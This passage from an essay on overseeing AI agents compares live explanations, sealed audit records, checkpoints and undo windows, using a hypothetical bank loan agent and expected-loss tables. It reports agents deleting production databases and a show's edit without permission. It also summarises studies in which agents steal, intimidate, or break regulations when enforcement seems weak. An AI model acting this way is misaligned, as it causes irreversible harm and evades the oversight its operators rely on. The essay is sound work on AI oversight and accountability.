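An overseer doesn't have to follow every step. Sending the letter is the only one of the loan agent's actions that affects the plumber. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends putting checkpoints before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that software can hold one action while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on that action. The bank could hold one doubtful letter while the agent processes the next 50 applications.

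The volume of records is also a problem for people who read them later. When Anthropic and METR investigated incidents, both had to leave much of the reading to AI models.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who work with automation for long periods lose the skills they need to oversee it. Their concern is live oversight, but the problem affects records as well. If nobody at the bank has assessed a loan for two years, the bank may have nobody left who can tell from a file that the agent should not have divided by six.

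### Harm that a review cannot undo

A later reader can rerun the agent and compare hundreds of files, which the officer can't do in a minute. But the officer can stop the letter and collect evidence that isn't in the record yet. For example, if a temporary fault made the account system drop a statement, she could repeat the request and see the fault.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, along with all its backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours. Information Age reports that the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent had no permission to do this. Even a perfect log of the deletion would not have prevented the outage.

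PocketOS recovered its data. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, already gave dashboard users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but carried out the same command immediately when it came from software. Railway now applies the delay to both. Others may not have recovered their data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes the loss of months of work on a finished season.

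Nobody could have read an explanation in nine seconds either. An explanation given at the time helps only if the system delays the action until someone has read it, so whoever designs the explanation also has to build in that delay.

Nian and colleagues respond to the related objection that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them later. They argue that one mechanism can do both, as in Aegis. Both are useful because a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of who made it.

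This is a good reason to think that keeping records doesn't require giving up prevention. It also weakens the case for relying on records alone, because a bank that already intercepts every action to record it gains little by giving up the ability to block actions. But a blocker can only apply the rules it has, so without a check for missing statements it would probably let the plumber's letter through.

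### Does the prospect of review improve conduct?

Tetlock and colleagues found that people sometimes think more carefully about a decision when they expect to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. It is less clear that an AI agent does the same.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested signed records in a simulated town. Ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. In one version, the software signed every action and put it in a shared record, but nobody used the record to block or punish anything. The agents committed an average of 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 without signatures. With three runs of each version and large differences between runs, the researchers saw no meaningful effect.

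They then let agents report crimes from anywhere in the town, and the software punished the offender when it could prove the report. It could prove 92% of reports with the signed record and 42% with simulated witness evidence. But with either kind of evidence, the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 punishments. It had been instructed to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict.

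The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when proof was certain and 28 when it was not, so the prospect of being caught may have influenced them. But their instructions also stated that every reported crime would be proven, so the experiment can't separate the record's effect from the announcement's. Blocking the four criminal actions prevented every crime in all eight runs that used no other measure. The experiment used one model and had one dominant offender, and the researchers had designed the recording system themselves.

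Their figures also show why good evidence is not enough to deter crime. An agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported about 33% of crimes, so even if every report was proven, the expected penalty was 0.33 × 210 = 69 points, less than the gain. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. A bank that expects nobody to read its logs faces a similar calculation.

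Models respond to what their instructions say about enforcement, but not always in the intended direction. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 models to recommend a supplier. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, and certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much. When the instructions stated the rule firmly and mentioned no penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time, as if the fine were worth paying. When they said an audit was likely and the fine was larger, it always complied.

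News that another company had been punished could have a large effect. With a more neutral wording of the rule and weak enforcement, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% when it read that another company had been fined. These figures each come from at most 25 trials. They suggest that telling the loan agent about a possible audit could make it more or less careful, depending on the model and the wording.

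Other experiments also have mixed results. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting players punish each other did not increase cooperation among AI agents of any size tested, although it does among people. *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o agents joined a group that punished free-riders, while agents trained for reasoning chose a group without punishment and exploited it.

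*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) found that heavier punishment led agents to cooperate. But the researchers had assigned each agent a strategy, and punishment affected which strategies spread through the group. That is more like a developer replacing a bad model than an agent learning to avoid a penalty.

By month 14, the bank may have retired its loan agent. A review can then have an effect only if it reaches people who can change the next agent. The supplier could retrain the model on cases where it ignored missing data, as long as the retraining doesn't merely teach the model to stop mentioning the gaps. A fine could give the bank a reason to demand this retraining. Hyland-Wood and colleagues likewise argue that courts, contracts and regulation can still act on the owners of agents, and that these institutions need reliable evidence.

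This works only if somebody is responsible for the agent. *Who Can Say No?* recommends giving each agent a named owner and an expiry date. It cites a survey, run for a company that sells control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. The person held responsible also has to be the right one. If the loan officer becomes the moral crumple zone, taking all the blame when the plumber is refused a loan, the supplier has no reason to fix its model.

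A record also deters no one if it is unlikely to be read, and Anthropic's transcripts of real break-ins sat unread for months. Defenders of records can reply that companies should schedule reviews and use software to read every file. That would help, but the sooner a review happens, the more it resembles live oversight. For example, a program that checks each refusal at four o'clock can still stop a refusal letter due to go out at five.

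### An expected-loss comparison

A rough calculation shows when a record can replace a live explanation. Let H be the harm a wrong action causes if nobody intervenes. Let p be the chance that an overseer stops it in time, q the chance that someone discovers it later, and r the share of the harm that they can then undo. The expected loss from one wrong action is:

H × (1 − p) × (1 − q × r)

In the examples below, which use invented numbers, an overseer stops 50% of wrong actions with a good live explanation and 10% without one. For the loan agent, the record helps only if someone reviews it within a week. People would notice a missing database with or without a record.

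| | Loan agent | Database agent, permanent deletion | Database agent, 48-hour undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if nobody intervenes | €5,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Later discovery with a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Later discovery without a record | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of harm that people can undo later | 80% | 0% | 95% |
| **Expected loss, live explanation only** | €2,500 | €250,000 | €12,500 |
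| **Expected loss, record only** | €1,260 | €450,000 | €22,500 |
| **Expected loss, both** | €700 | €250,000 | €12,500 |

For the loan agent, the record alone leads to a lower expected loss than the live explanation alone, unless people can undo less than about 49% of the harm or the review finds fewer than about 56% of the mistakes. If the bank waited 14 months for a complaint, it might discover 5% of wrong refusals and be able to undo 30% of the harm from them. The expected loss would then be €4,433, barely less than the €4,500 with neither a record nor a live explanation.

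A record of the database agent's decision does not reduce the loss from this deletion, though it may help prevent the next one. Adding the 48-hour undo reduces the loss far more than a live explanation does. Making an action reversible is therefore often more useful than explaining it.

We can use the same numbers to work out how much of the officer's time a live explanation is worth. If the bank already has a good record, the explanation saves another €560 per wrong refusal, or €5.60 per refusal if one in 100 is wrong. The officer's time costs €42 an hour, or €0.70 a minute, so she could spend up to eight minutes on each file before the check cost more than it saved. If one deletion in 10,000 is wrong, checking a permanent deletion is worth €20, or about 28 minutes, but checking one that can be undone is worth only €1.

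These results depend heavily on how well the live explanation works. If it raised the officer's detection rate from 10% to just 14%, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, it would be worth €0.56 per refusal, which is less than a minute of her time costs. The bank would then do better to improve the message, or have software choose which files she sees, than to have her read them all.

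### One decision in two layers

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability, legibility, interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents, in an international report on AI safety research. The bank can combine them by giving the officer a short message whose facts cite entries in a fuller, sealed trace. For the plumber, it might read:

*Refuse €15,000. Average income €2,083, minimum €2,200 (entry 3). Statements requested: 6. Statements received: 5 (entries 1 and 2). Agent's statement of its reason: "Income is below the minimum."*

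Ordinary software copies the figures from the trace, so the agent can't misreport them. The agent writes only the last sentence, which is labelled so that both readers know nobody has established that the stated cause was the real one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an explanation should be faithful, current and useful enough for someone to decide whether to permit, halt, reverse, escalate or contest an action. This message meets the last part of that test only if the officer can act on it, so the software also holds any letter where the number of statements received differs from the number requested. The hold continues past five o'clock if she is in a meeting.

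When she opens the message at 10:14, she sees the mismatch and clicks through to the account system's reply. She finds that the plumber opened his account only five months ago, corrects the average to €2,500 and approves the loan. The trace records the original calculation, her correction and the time of each.

Suppose instead that she releases the letter without looking further. Fourteen months later, the regulator gets the trace from the bank and its fingerprint from an outside witness, and confirms that nobody has changed the file since that morning. The regulator reads the account system's reply and the bank's instructions before reading the agent's statement. A copy of the screen shows that the mismatch was in front of the officer when she released the letter. The regulator can then have the agent rerun with a different occupation. It can also search for every other refusal with a missing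 statement.

The bank should also review files before anyone complains. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs, and planting errors to see whether overseers catch them. They caution that such tests are also workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge staff.

Storing and sealing the text costs little compared with people's time. If the bank handles 100,000 applications and 3% of them trigger a hold that takes five minutes to resolve, the holds take 250 hours, or €10,500 at the same hourly rate. Reviewing a random 1% of files for 20 minutes each takes another 333 hours, or €14,000. The total of €24,500 is less than the harm from five wrong refusals in the earlier example, but it excludes the cost of building the system. Applicants with harmless mismatches would also wait longer for an answer, and the bank would have to protect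 the statements it keeps.

Some failures would remain. If the account system returned six statements but one belonged to another customer, the figures would match and the software would release the letter. If the agent treated the plumber differently because of his occupation, every fact in the message could be correct and the officer would see nothing wrong. If nearly all holds were harmless, she might start releasing them out of habit. A random review of 1% of files could reveal a repeated fault, but it would have only a 1% chance of including the plumber's own file.

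The plumber also needs a way to challenge the refusal. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 papers and other public documents on agents. Logs or monitoring were clearly visible in 37, checkpoints before consequential actions in six, and a way for people to contest an action in one. A single researcher coded the documents, which may have left out controls that the systems had. The bank could include in its refusal letter the trace's reference number, the number of statements the agent used, and the name of someone who can reopen the case. The plumber knows how long he has had his account, so he might spot the mistake that week.
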